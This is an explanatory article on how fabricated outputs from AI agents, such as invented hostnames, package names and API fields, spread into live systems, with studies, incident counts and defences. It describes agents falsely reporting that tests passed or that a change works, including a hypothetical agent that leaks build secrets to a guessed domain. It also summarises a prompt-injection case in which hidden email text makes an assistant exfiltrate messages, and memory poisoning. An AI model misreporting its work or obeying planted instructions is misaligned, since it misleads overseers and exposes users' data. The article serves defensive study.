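# How fabricated outputs cascade when AI agents use tools, write code and change cloud resources

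## How an agent turns a false statement into a change in a live system

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, run commands and change the servers and databases they rent from cloud providers. Language models can state false things as fluently as true ones, a failure called hallucination. A chatbot's false statement changes nothing in a live system unless a person acts on it, but the program running an agent can act on one directly, often within seconds. An invented server address can end up in a configuration file, and a mistake about which database is the test copy can lead the agent to delete the wrong one. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) lists hallucination among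 the failures already seen in other AI systems that matter more in agents.

Fabricated output is a false name, value, report or description of a system's state that a model produces without evidence and presents as fact. This includes guesses that the model does not mark as guesses. A cascade occurs when later steps treat a false statement as true and so produce further errors or damage.

### The loop

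A run begins with a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and writes text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a shell command or create a server. The surrounding program, not the model, extracts and executes the request, then appends the result to the text. The model then reads the prompt, its earlier output and the results so far, and writes the next piece. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

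*Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as a triple of the model's reasoning (c), the action the program executes (a), and the observation that comes back (o). The model writes both c and a, so after the prompt, outside information enters only through o.

By the next step, everything the model has written or received from a tool is context, meaning the text that the model sees when it chooses what to do. Most systems mark which passages came from a tool and which from the model, but not whether anything supports them. "The service listens on port 8443" reads the same whether the model copied the number from a configuration file twenty steps ago or made it up. When a run grows too long and the program replaces the early part with a summary, the marks may be lost too. Arize's *What Are Cascading Failures?* compares this with ordinary software, where a type system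 rejects a value of the wrong kind as it passes from one part of a program to another. There is no such check between an agent's steps, and by the time something visibly breaks, the bad value has already been repeated in restatements, summaries and tool calls.

A wrong premise also affects how the model interprets later evidence. In an example from tianpan.co's *Cascading Context Corruption* (2026), an agent concludes that a service uses REST when it uses GraphQL (two incompatible styles of software interface). Its calls then fail quietly or return misleading results, which the agent interprets as if the service used REST. So feedback that should correct the mistake can reinforce it. Some agents also save notes for future runs. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of one widely used agent program, describes how unverified information can enter this saved state and return as trusted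 context in later runs.

### Three kinds of fabricated output

The simplest kind of false statement is an invented name or value, such as a hostname (the name by which programs reach a computer over a network), a software package, a setting in a request or an account number. Sinha and colleagues describe agents that call tools that don't exist, and agents that choose the right tool but make up its arguments. Often the invention causes an error, as a call to a missing tool does, and the agent can try again, but it is dangerous when a system accepts it.

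A false belief about a system's state is harder to catch, because every name in the resulting command may be real. The agent may wrongly believe that a folder exists, or that a database belongs to staging (a separate copy used for testing) when it belongs to production (the live system that customers use). Such a command passes a check on names and syntax, even though it should not run.

An agent can also falsely tell a person that the tests passed, a backup exists or the change is reversible. Such a report removes the person's reason to check, even though it doesn't itself change any server. It can result from what Sinha and colleagues call a "likelihood trap", in which a tool call fails and the model writes a plausible account of the missing result instead of reporting the error. They describe this as a pattern from industrial systems but give no counts.

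These fabrications all differ from an instruction planted by an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on the security organisation OWASP's list of agent risks, gives a typical case of a planted instruction. An attacker sends an email containing hidden text. When a user later asks an assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant follows the hidden text and sends earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. A filter on incoming material has at least a chance of finding text that an attacker wrote to cause this, but there is no hostile text to find when a model makes up a hostname.

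An attack and a model's own fabrication can look identical from the outside. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an assistant tells a finance clerk that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". It says this because an attacker slipped an entry into its memory, but a model could produce the same sentence without any attacker. An investigator could tell which had happened only from a record of the run that includes the source of each statement.

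### A constructed cascade

The following case is hypothetical. An engineer asks an agent to make the build pipeline notify the team whenever a build finishes. (A pipeline is a program that builds, tests and releases software each time somebody changes the code.) The agent searches the code for the address of the company's notification service and finds none. The model then writes that the service is at `notify.example.com`, where example.com stands for a domain the company does not own. The only evidence for this address is that it follows the usual naming pattern for such services.

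Next the agent edits the deployment file, which holds the pipeline's instructions. It adds a step that sends the build log to the new address. To make failed builds easier to diagnose, the step also sends the output of `env`, a command that lists every setting in the build environment. Those settings include the credentials the build needs to access other systems, in this case a cloud token and a database password. The agent then runs a syntax check, which the file passes because the check tests only whether the file is well formed, not who owns the new address.

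When the agent rereads the file to confirm the edit, the tool result includes the hostname it guessed a few steps earlier. The guess now appears in the context as file content, like everything else in the repository. In its closing message, the agent tells the engineer that notifications are set up and working, although none has ever been sent. The engineer sees a sensible summary above a short change and approves it.

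No model takes part after this point. The pipeline runs at the next code change and looks up the domain name. If nobody has registered the domain, the lookup fails and adds a warning to the build log that nobody reads. The only harm so far is a missing notification, but anyone who later registers the domain and sets up a server there can receive the secrets from the next build. If somebody already owns the domain and runs a server that accepts the request, the pipeline sends the secrets on the first run and on every run after it. Deleting the line prevents further leaks, but the company still has to replace every credential already exposed.

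Any one of three ordinary measures would have broken this chain: looking up the hostname before the edit, allowing the pipeline to contact only listed hosts, or running the notification step without access to the secrets. All three work even if the model invents a hostname, which researchers who have measured this find that models do.

### How errors add up over a long run

Agents take many steps, and a simple formula captures why that matters. Let p be the chance of an error at each step and suppose that the steps are independent. One step goes right with probability 1 − p, and all n steps go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

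1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 50, the chance that at least one step goes wrong is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. That chance passes 50% at 69 steps and reaches 87% at 200. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the 50-step chance to about 5%. Sinha and colleagues assert that reliability "decays exponentially" as runs grow longer, as this formula implies, but their position paper reports no measurement of the decay.

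The arithmetic is right but misleading, mainly because errors are not independent. In the constructed case, one invented name caused the errors in the edit, the reread and the final report. Suppose 100 runs of 50 steps each contain 50 errors in total, so that p is again 1%. If the errors fall at random, about 39 of the runs contain at least one. If they come in clumps of ten, only five runs contain any, with ten errors each. If p counts only new errors and not their consequences, the 39% may stand, but it doesn't measure how much follows from each error. Clumping seems more realistic. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports research in which a single root error spread through an agent's later decisions until the whole task failed.

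The formula also leaves out recovery. Agents often recover from an error by reading the message a failed command returns and trying something else. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they matter, the chance of an unrepaired error per step falls to p(1 − r). With r = 80%, the 50-step figure drops from 39% to under 10%. (The 80% is for illustration; experiments that plant errors on purpose give measured values.) The debugging method in the research just mentioned improved recovery by roughly a quarter. However, recovery depends on a signal that something went wrong, and fabricated outputs differ greatly in whether they produce one. For example, a misspelt command fails at once, but a command that deletes the wrong database runs without returning an error.

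Steps also differ in what they can do, but the formula counts an error in reading a file the same as an error in deleting one. A better description of a run would record where the first error occurred, whether anything caught it, and what the agent could do next. Sinha and colleagues propose measuring the first two with the position of the first error and the share of runs in which a check catches an error and the system recovers. They also propose scoring a run by its least certain step instead of the average across its steps, which suits cases where one wrong premise decides the outcome.

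### OWASP's definition of cascading failures

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) publishes widely used lists of software security risks. On 9 December 2025 it added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Entry ASI08 is "Cascading Failures", which the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes as false signals that spread through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". In the fuller definition in Sotiropoulos's January slides, a "single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents", and the agents' chained autonomous actions amplify the harm. The slide is labelled "release candidate", but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* prints the same sentence. Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in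 agentic AI* quotes another OWASP sentence, which emphasises "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin".

A cascade in OWASP's sense can start with a hallucination, an attack or a software bug. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson on ASI08, gives a hypothetical example that starts with a bug. A cloud-cost interface begins to report processor use in the wrong unit, so services that run at 30% to 80% of capacity appear to run at 3% to 8%. A planning agent stores the conclusion that production is underused. An automatic rule approves its plan, and another agent shrinks the servers. Alerts then fall because the overloaded parts can no longer send them, and a monitoring agent reports success. Restoring the servers would not prevent a repeat, because the planning agent's memory still records the cuts as a success and it would propose them again.

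A cascade can occur within a single agent's work. An agent that takes fifty steps reads its own output dozens of times, and the invented hostname above needed only one agent and one pipeline. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes chain reactions that run through a single agent's planning, memory and execution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a narrower view, in which one agent's wrong output is an isolated error and only a system of agents turns it into a chain. The one-line definition also covers only interlinked agents, but the full sentence that Adversa AI quotes includes spread across sessions or workflows, which allows for a cascade within one agent's work.

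Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that OWASP and Microsoft both build their lists around attackers and treat accidents as edge cases. Cyera sells data-security software and has a commercial interest in a new category of risk, but the slides partly support its argument. Their explanation of how ASI08 arises repeats, almost word for word, the one for memory poisoning, in which attackers inject false content. Only the example that follows allows for a hallucination as the cause. In that example, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network in response.

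### What incident collections record

The AI Incident Database groups public reports of AI failures into incidents, the OECD's monitor clusters news stories about them, and the AIAAIC repository also includes controversies. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out that none of these collections requires the details that matter for agents, such as what tools the agent had and whether a safeguard worked. Their own registry holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In 92 of them, no adversary supplied the trigger, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. These accidents include destructive shell commands, unrequested posts and failures of physical machines. Kumar, HN and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because they work for a company that sells agent-security products.

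In a larger count from Cyera, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, of which 188 involved direct harm and no outside attacker. Their largest category, real-world damage, included 65 deletions of data or code and 23 "silent integrity failures", such as fabricated records and fake test passes.

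The count of 188 is itself somewhat uncertain. Elsewhere the same article uses that number for a different group, cases that touched production environments, and the three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The collection also includes stalled robotaxis and runaway bills, so it is not a count of fabricated outputs. It does show that accidents without an attacker have happened at companies more than a handful of times.

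The 188 failures cannot establish how often agents fail. Calculating that rate requires the total number of agent runs, which nobody has published. If the 188 were every failure, the rate would be about one in 5,300 over a million runs and about one in 5.3 million over a billion. The count is surely incomplete, and Halamish and Tokarev think companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or sloppy permissions. They found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. Wider use means more runs, so the number of failures could rise even if the failure rate stayed the same or fell.

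Kumar and colleagues show that the share of records involving real harm depends heavily on which sources are included. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the 75 records from one independent researcher's site, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The registry also shows real harm in 54% of records on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on assistants, but this gap too is affected by the kinds of reports collected. Reports about assistants are mostly researchers' demonstrations of vulnerabilities, which seldom hurt anyone, while far more of the reports about autonomous systems describe accidents and attacks in the field. NASA similarly warns that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects cannot be used to estimate how often anything happens.

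Failures that had no consequences are the ones most often missing from the records. If an agent invents a hostname, gets a lookup error and corrects the name, no database records it. For 390 of the 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found no information in the sources on how any safeguard performed, and they note that "controls that hold are seldom reported".

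## Invented hostnames and package names

A language model writes a name one fragment at a time, favouring fragments that are likely to follow the text so far, without looking the name up. The most likely result is the real name if it appeared often in the training data, or a typical name of that kind if the real one appeared rarely or never. For example, many companies put their billing page at an address that begins with "billing", so a model asked about a company's billing page tends to produce such an address even when the company doesn't have one.

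Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how much training data matters. They gave six models only the name of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and asked for the command to download it. The command must include the name of the account that owns the project. The models named a wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4% for ten popular projects from 2025. The two GPT models often repeated the project's name as the owner's. Spira and colleagues chose the 2025 projects because the models had little chance to learn their owners, so the 92.4% rate describes a hard case rather than project names in general.

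Models invent names even when little is left to chance. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely fragment of text. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that OpenAI's models invented only slightly fewer names at temperature 0 than at 1, although the rate climbed steeply above 1. Often the false name is the model's most probable answer, so the same name keeps coming back, which gives attackers a reason to register it.

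### How an invented name becomes dangerous

In the example address `billing.acme.test/invoices`, .test is an ending reserved for examples. The company has registered `acme.test`, the part that a buyer can own, which engineers call the registrable domain. Only the company can create subdomains, which add names to the left of it, as in `billing.acme.test`. The part after the slash is the path, and the company's own server determines what to return for it.

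A model can get any of these parts wrong. A wrong path usually returns an error page from the real company. A wrong subdomain usually fails to resolve, meaning that no network address is found for the name. A stranger cannot normally take over either one. But `acme-billing.test` would be a separate domain that anybody could buy. The buyer could then collect whatever agents or their code sent there, such as the build secrets in the constructed cascade.

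Public package registries work similarly, since the first person to upload a package under an unclaimed name generally owns that name. Security researchers use the term "slopsquatting" for registering package names that models invent. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes the same risk for web domains and GitHub accounts that appear in generated code.

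### Unit 42's study of invented domains

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting*, a large-scale measurement of invented web addresses, on 30 June 2026. Unit 42 uses "phantom squatting" to mean registering domains that models invent.

Unit 42 built a program that researched 913 brands, in fields from banking to logistics, and wrote 685,339 prompts about their portals, products and developer services. Unit 42 ran each prompt at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5 on two unnamed models, a "mini-class" model released in April 2025 and a "lite-class" model released that June. After discarding answers that contained no address or stated that the address was unknown, it had 2.1 million distinct URLs (full web addresses). It tested whether each URL was live, checked the live ones for signs of malicious activity and put unregistered domains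 on a watch list.

Of these URLs, 809,455 (37.28%) led nowhere, and Unit 42 labels them all "non-existent domains". The rate was 34.64% at the lowest temperature, 32.52% at the middle one and 43.10% at the highest, so lowering the temperature did not solve the problem here either. Threat-intelligence systems flagged another 13,229 URLs (0.61%) as malicious, two-thirds of them for malware. Unit 42 also describes these as hallucinated, but a flagged URL exists, and a model may have recalled it from training data.

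Unit 42 then sorted the 809,455 dead URLs by the part that the model had invented. This was a path on a real domain in 49.7% of them, a subdomain of an existing domain in 39.5%, and the whole domain in 10.8%, or about 87,630 URLs. A stranger could register only the wholly invented domains. The lite-class model had a lower rate of dead URLs than the mini-class one, 27.5% against 44.6%, but a fifth of its dead URLs had a wholly invented domain, about twice the share in the combined data.

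### The count of 250,000 domains

Unit 42's best-known figure, "approximately 250,000" unregistered domains available to attackers, is inconsistent with its own breakdown. Each URL contains exactly one registrable domain, so 87,630 URLs can yield at most 87,630 domains, and fewer if any share one. The other 89.2% of URLs cannot add to that total, because Unit 42 defines them as being on domains that someone already owns.

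The total and the breakdown cannot both be right as published, but a different sorting rule might explain the gap. Unit 42 may have filed invented URLs such as `admin.acme-shop.test` under subdomains even when nobody owned `acme-shop.test`. If so, up to 320,000 more URLs could point to unregistered domains, which would make 250,000 possible. Its published examples give some support to this, since they include addresses beginning with "admin", "billing" and "sandbox" on a domain that nobody registered until weeks later. But its description of the subdomain group would then be wrong, and 10.8% would understate the share of URLs with an unregistered domain.

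The domain name system resolves only hostnames, so an invented path on a real site produces a broken link on the real company's domain, rather than a hostname that fails to resolve. Without the paths, the share of URLs whose hostname did not resolve falls from 37.28% to about 19%. The share that a stranger could exploit by buying a domain is about 4% on Unit 42's definitions, and could approach 19% only if nearly all the subdomains were also on unregistered domains.

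Even these lower rates come from questions designed to produce false addresses. Unit 42 says its prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the "payment gateway sandbox" of a postal service's online shop, which presupposes that the shop has one. Discarding answers without an address also removed the cases in which a model responded well. The models were small and cheap, and about a year old when the study appeared. Unit 42's article recommends Palo Alto Networks products that filter URLs and domains, so the company benefits if readers think the threat is large.

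*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, including those with wrong paths. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which suggests that the pages never existed. Most of these systems had web search, and none faced trick questions. Their rates could be lower than Unit 42's 37% because of the prompts, the search tools or the models, but the two studies cannot separate these causes.

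Taking more steps did not reliably reduce invented links. Google's research agent, which searches and summarises many times before it answers, had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13.3%, while Google's single-search systems were all below 5%. OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5%, so the design of the agent seems to matter more than the number of steps.

### The domain predicted 23 days early

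On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's program collected 13 invented URLs on a domain that resembled the online shop of a national postal service. Both models had produced the domain, and it appeared at all three temperatures. Nobody owned it, so it went on the watch list. On 31 March somebody registered it and set up Montana Empire, a ready-made phishing kit that copied the shop and collected card details and identity documents. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day. In another case, a domain was registered 51 days after the prediction and then served a malicious Android app.

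Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and Unit 42's program both got the name from a model's prediction, but the published evidence doesn't establish that. A folder left in the kit shows that the attacker used an AI coding assistant to write it, but not that the assistant suggested the domain. Attackers were combining brand names with ordinary words long before this, a practice that *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how models judge domain names, lists as combosquatting. A watch list of tens or hundreds of thousands of such names will include some that attackers choose without a model suggesting them. In one of Unit 42's cases, a fake site for a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before the program first produced it.

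Unit 42 reports no control group, so it is unclear whether attackers registered the names on its list more often than equally plausible names that the models did not produce. It also identifies no victim who reached a fake site through a model's answer. The case does support using a list of names that models tend to invent to give defenders days or weeks of warning about some phishing sites, even if attackers thought of the names independently.

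### Invented package names

A software package is reusable code that a programmer or an agent can download with a single command. Python's main public registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so a malicious package can do harm even if the victim makes no further mistake.

An early test showed that a package name invented by a model could attract downloads. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* recounts how Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noted which nonexistent packages they recommended repeatedly. One was `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads may have been people's own mistakes, because the correct name, `huggingface[cli]`, is so similar.

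Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large study of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models about 19,200 prompts per programming language, which produced 576,000 code samples. Half the prompts came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers and by asking each model which packages its code or the original task needed. They then checked the names against complete lists from PyPI and npm. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

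They also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by asking a question repeatedly, and can expect other users who ask the same question to get them too. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the models tested.

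All those models are now obsolete. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers by running the same prompts in April 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model, DeepSeek, no longer did worse than the rest. All five models invented 104 names in common, and just over half of these were one character away from the name of a real package.

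Those figures come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Much of the earlier excess arose because Churilov had counted some correct import names as invented packages. Python programs often import a package under a different name from the one used to install it, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`. The models also did not search or try to install anything, so the study measures what they write, not what an agent ends up running. An agent that tries to install a missing package usually gets an error and can look for the right one.

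That error disappears when somebody registers the name, and Churilov measured how often this happens. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. One of the 25 carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The list of names that all the models had invented was accidentally public for most of that time, which allowed a comparison with unpublished names. Publication had no visible effect, but the samples were too small to reveal anything less than a jump from about 1% to more than 10%. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

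So attackers had claimed very few of these invented names, despite the low cost. The chance that an attacker has already claimed any given one seems small, but coding assistants answer so many requests that even a small chance can produce victims.

### Invented names in agents' instructions

Agents also load skills, which are files of plain-language instructions for a task. Anthropic published a standard for these in December 2025, and public registries now list more than a million. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 12 combinations of models and agent programs to recommend skills, using 15,000 prompts. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the different names each system recommended did not exist. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave no recommendation for 91% of the prompts, but 81 of the 234 names it gave did not exist. Most of the models finished training before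 the standard appeared, which makes this a hard case like the 2025 GitHub projects. The percentages also count each name once, so a name invented once has as much weight as a real skill recommended a hundred times.

As a test, Yuan and colleagues put a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code tended to invent. They repeated the original question in an isolated environment, and the agent recommended the name again. When they told it to install the skill, it found theirs and installed it.

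An invented package name has also spread outside the laboratory. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the package name `react-codeshift` to a single change in a public code repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 model-written skill files, with no sign that a person had reviewed them. At least two contained instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`, a command that would download the package from npm if necessary and then run it, but no such package existed. The name seems to combine those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

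Other programmers then copied the files. About 100 copies of the repository kept the skill in its original place, one user put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese with the command intact. By January 2026 this one invented command had spread to 237 repositories, none of them major. It would have failed for anyone who tried it, so most people who copied it probably never did.

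Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. Eriksen says that unwanted packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from automated copying and security scans, and none afterwards. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill file. That is plausible, but download counts do not identify who made the request. No harm followed, because a researcher claimed the name first. An attacker who had registered it instead could have run code on several machines a day without contacting anyone.

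Each new agent received the command as part of its instructions, which agents are built to follow. npx asks for confirmation before downloading an unfamiliar package, but Eriksen expects both agents and people to agree without checking.

### Which checks catch an invented name

The obvious check is to look up the package in its registry or the hostname in the domain name system. This takes almost no effort and catches any name that nobody has registered. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links before the final answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the model has to act on the results. In a preliminary trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano repeatedly proposed links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

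A lookup shows that a name exists, but not who registered it or why. If an invented package name is unregistered, the lookup fails, but the installation would have failed anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup succeeds and the installation delivers the attacker's code. The lookup therefore catches the mistake only while it is mostly harmless. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) call this "the illusion of verification" in *Package Hallucinations*. They add that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a matching GitHub project, which may also deceive a careful person. Lists of known bad sites have a similar gap, because a newly registered domain has no record of abuse.

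A name that is unregistered when it is looked up may stay in a configuration file or a skill for years, and someone could register it in that time. A failed lookup is therefore a reason to remove the name, not just to carry on without it.

Spracklen and Churilov also treated a name as real if it existed when the model produced it, so a name that an attacker had already registered counted as a correct answer. Churilov partly corrected for this by searching records of known malware.

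One remedy is to examine the package as well as its name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a checker that looks a name up on PyPI and then estimates whether the package is genuine, mainly from how many people maintain it and whether it links to a GitHub project. The checker flagged 179 package suggestions, and 90 of them used names that existed, so a lookup alone would have passed them. Those 90 flags don't show how many invented names attackers had claimed, because 36 were for `pil`, a name programmers use every day to load the image package Pillow, and many of the other names also resemble real projects. The estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can add a GitHub link.

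Models invent fewer names when they are given real ones to choose from. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that this cut the average rate of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Yuan and colleagues reduced the rate for skills from 40.8% to 3.2% in four open models, although even the best-protected system found the right skill only about once in six attempts. In *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), retraining the model to suppress invented package names reduced them by 88%. Churilov points out that this method relies on the registry to label names as real or false, so an attacker who registers an invented name early can get it treated as real. A list of names drawn from a public registry has the same weakness.

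Asking models to check their own output gives mixed results. In the 2024 study, three of four models could tell real Python packages from their own inventions more than 75% of the time. In the 2026 study of skills, the models did no better than chance, because they rejected about nine in ten names, real or invented. The results may differ because Python packages had been in the training data for years, while the skills were too new to be included.

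Searching the web helps an agent avoid invented names when the results show which names are real. Spira and colleagues found that the coding agent Cursor CLI chose the right GitHub project 93.4% of the time when it searched before downloading, and was wrong 99.1% of the time when it didn't. The agent decided when to search, so this was not a controlled trial, but an obvious explanation for the gap is that search results show the project owner's name. Search worked much less well for skills. If a model invents a skill called `file-system-operations`, a search will return plenty of pages about file systems, but none that shows whether a skill of that name exists.

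Once an attacker has registered an invented name, the useful checks are those that trace where the name came from. A company can require every new package or host to match the company's own records or the service's official documentation, neither of which a model's guess can change. Spracklen and colleagues recommend that a person verify each new package and that projects then record its hash, a fingerprint of the exact files. Later installations fail if the files differ from those the person approved. For hostnames, a network allowlist blocks connections to any host the company has not approved, even if the name resolves.

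## Wrong API fields, arguments and tool results

A model can make up the tool name, the fields (also called arguments or parameters) or the field values in a tool call. It can also make a correct call, get a correct result and then copy that result wrongly. These four errors differ mainly in whether any software detects them.

Calling a tool that does not exist is the least dangerous of these mistakes, because the program running the agent normally rejects the call with an error.

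The effect of a field that does not exist is less predictable. Suppose a model adds `encrypted: true` to a request for storage, but the API has no such field. Some APIs reject the whole request. Others ignore the field, carry out the rest of the request and report success.

Software usually accepts a wrong value in a real field, although it can reject text where a number belongs or a value outside a fixed list. A cloud provider will therefore refuse a misspelt region but accept any real one, including one the user didn't want.

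When a model miscopies a tool's result, nothing rejects the error. If a flight leaves at 16:40 and the model writes 18:40 in a table, the table is still correctly formatted, and the tool that returned the correct time has already finished running.

### An invented encryption field

Kubernetes is a system for running software across a group of machines. Users describe what they want in a text file and send it to a central API server. In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent for encrypted storage for a customer database. The agent writes a volume claim, which is a request for storage, and includes `encrypted: true`. Volume claims have no such field. Whether the disk is encrypted depends on the settings of the storage class that the claim refers to.

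The outcome depends on the request's `fieldValidation` parameter, which has three levels (Kubernetes, 2023). At Strict, the server rejects a request that contains an unknown field. At Warn, it carries out the request without that field and returns a warning. At Ignore, it drops the field without a warning. The server uses Warn if the request doesn't specify a level. The standard command-line program, kubectl, now requests Strict by default, as Kubernetes' design document for the feature, *KEP-2885*, proposed.

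If the agent uses kubectl, it gets an error that names the unknown field, and the server creates nothing. If it sends the same file through a script that calls the server directly and sets no validation level, the server creates the claim and reports success. The server also returns a warning, but the agent sees it only if the script prints it. The disk may still be encrypted if that is the default for its storage class, but the agent's setting had no effect, so the agent has no basis for telling the engineer that encryption is on.

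Ordinary software projects have the same gap. In *Enable strict field validation for CustomObject API calls*, a change proposed in February 2026, lsierant (2026) explains that a project's tests had created objects through a client library without strict validation. The server silently ignored unknown fields, which hid configuration errors. The proposed change turns on strict validation and corrects several faulty files.

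Reading the stored object back will often reveal a dropped field. In an example from the training company KodeKloud, a user submits `color: blue` and the stored object no longer contains it. However, people who define their own Kubernetes object types can mark part of a type as free-form, and the server keeps unknown fields there. An agent that read such an object back would find `encrypted: true` where it had put it, even if no program ever acted on the setting. The same false confirmation occurs in the constructed cascade, where the agent reread its own guess as file content.

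Terraform, HashiCorp's widely used infrastructure-as-code program, creates, changes and deletes servers, databases and networks to match descriptions in files. It is stricter about unknown fields. According to HashiCorp's *Configuration Syntax*, each type of resource has a schema that defines the types of its arguments. The command `terraform validate` checks a file against these schemas before anything changes in the cloud.

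In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *"Kms_key_arn" is not expected here*, the schema check caught what seems to be a person's mistake. The user tried to pass an encryption key to a module, a reusable bundle of Terraform code, that had no argument called `kms_key_arn`. Terraform stopped with the error "Unsupported argument". Someone who replied noticed that the user had also put the value in quotation marks, which turned a reference to the key into literal text. If the argument had existed and accepted text, the schema check would have missed this second mistake.

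Even Terraform has some free-form fields. Many cloud resources accept tags, which are labels with any name and value. An agent that learns that `encrypted` is not a valid argument could move it into the tags, where it would pass validation without encrypting the resource.

### How often models invent fields

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write Terraform files for 458 tasks on Amazon's cloud. Of these files, 288 failed the technical checks, with 774 errors in total. The most common errors were arguments that Terraform did not allow, with 326 cases. The model also produced 104 unsupported blocks (groups of arguments) and 44 references to resource types that do not exist.

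Terraform returns the same kind of error for an invented argument and an outdated one. To separate the two, Nekrasov and colleagues searched the change history of Terraform's Amazon plug-in from 2017 to 2025. Of the 326 arguments, 17 had once been valid, and they classified the other 309 (94.8%) as hallucinated. This method treats an argument as invented if the history doesn't list it as deprecated. The 309 may also include real arguments used in the wrong place, because Terraform's error shows only that an argument is wrong in that position. Still, outdated knowledge can explain only a small part of GPT-4o's errors.

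Terraform code written for an older version of a plug-in can fail with a newer one. HashiCorp has a support page about one block that worked before version 6 of the Amazon plug-in but now causes an error. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) ran most of its tests against version 6 and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models often failed because they wrote syntax from older versions.

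Only 13 of the 774 errors that Nekrasov and colleagues counted were wrong values. Models may choose wrong values more often than this count suggests, because Terraform reports only those that break one of its rules. If the model had chosen a real network but not the right one, the file would have passed.

Newer models make fewer of the errors that Terraform can detect. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on 186 tasks from an updated version of the same benchmark. On the first attempt, without documentation, GPT-4o failed validation on 76 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 28, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, on 144. These failures include missing arguments and other faults as well as invented fields.

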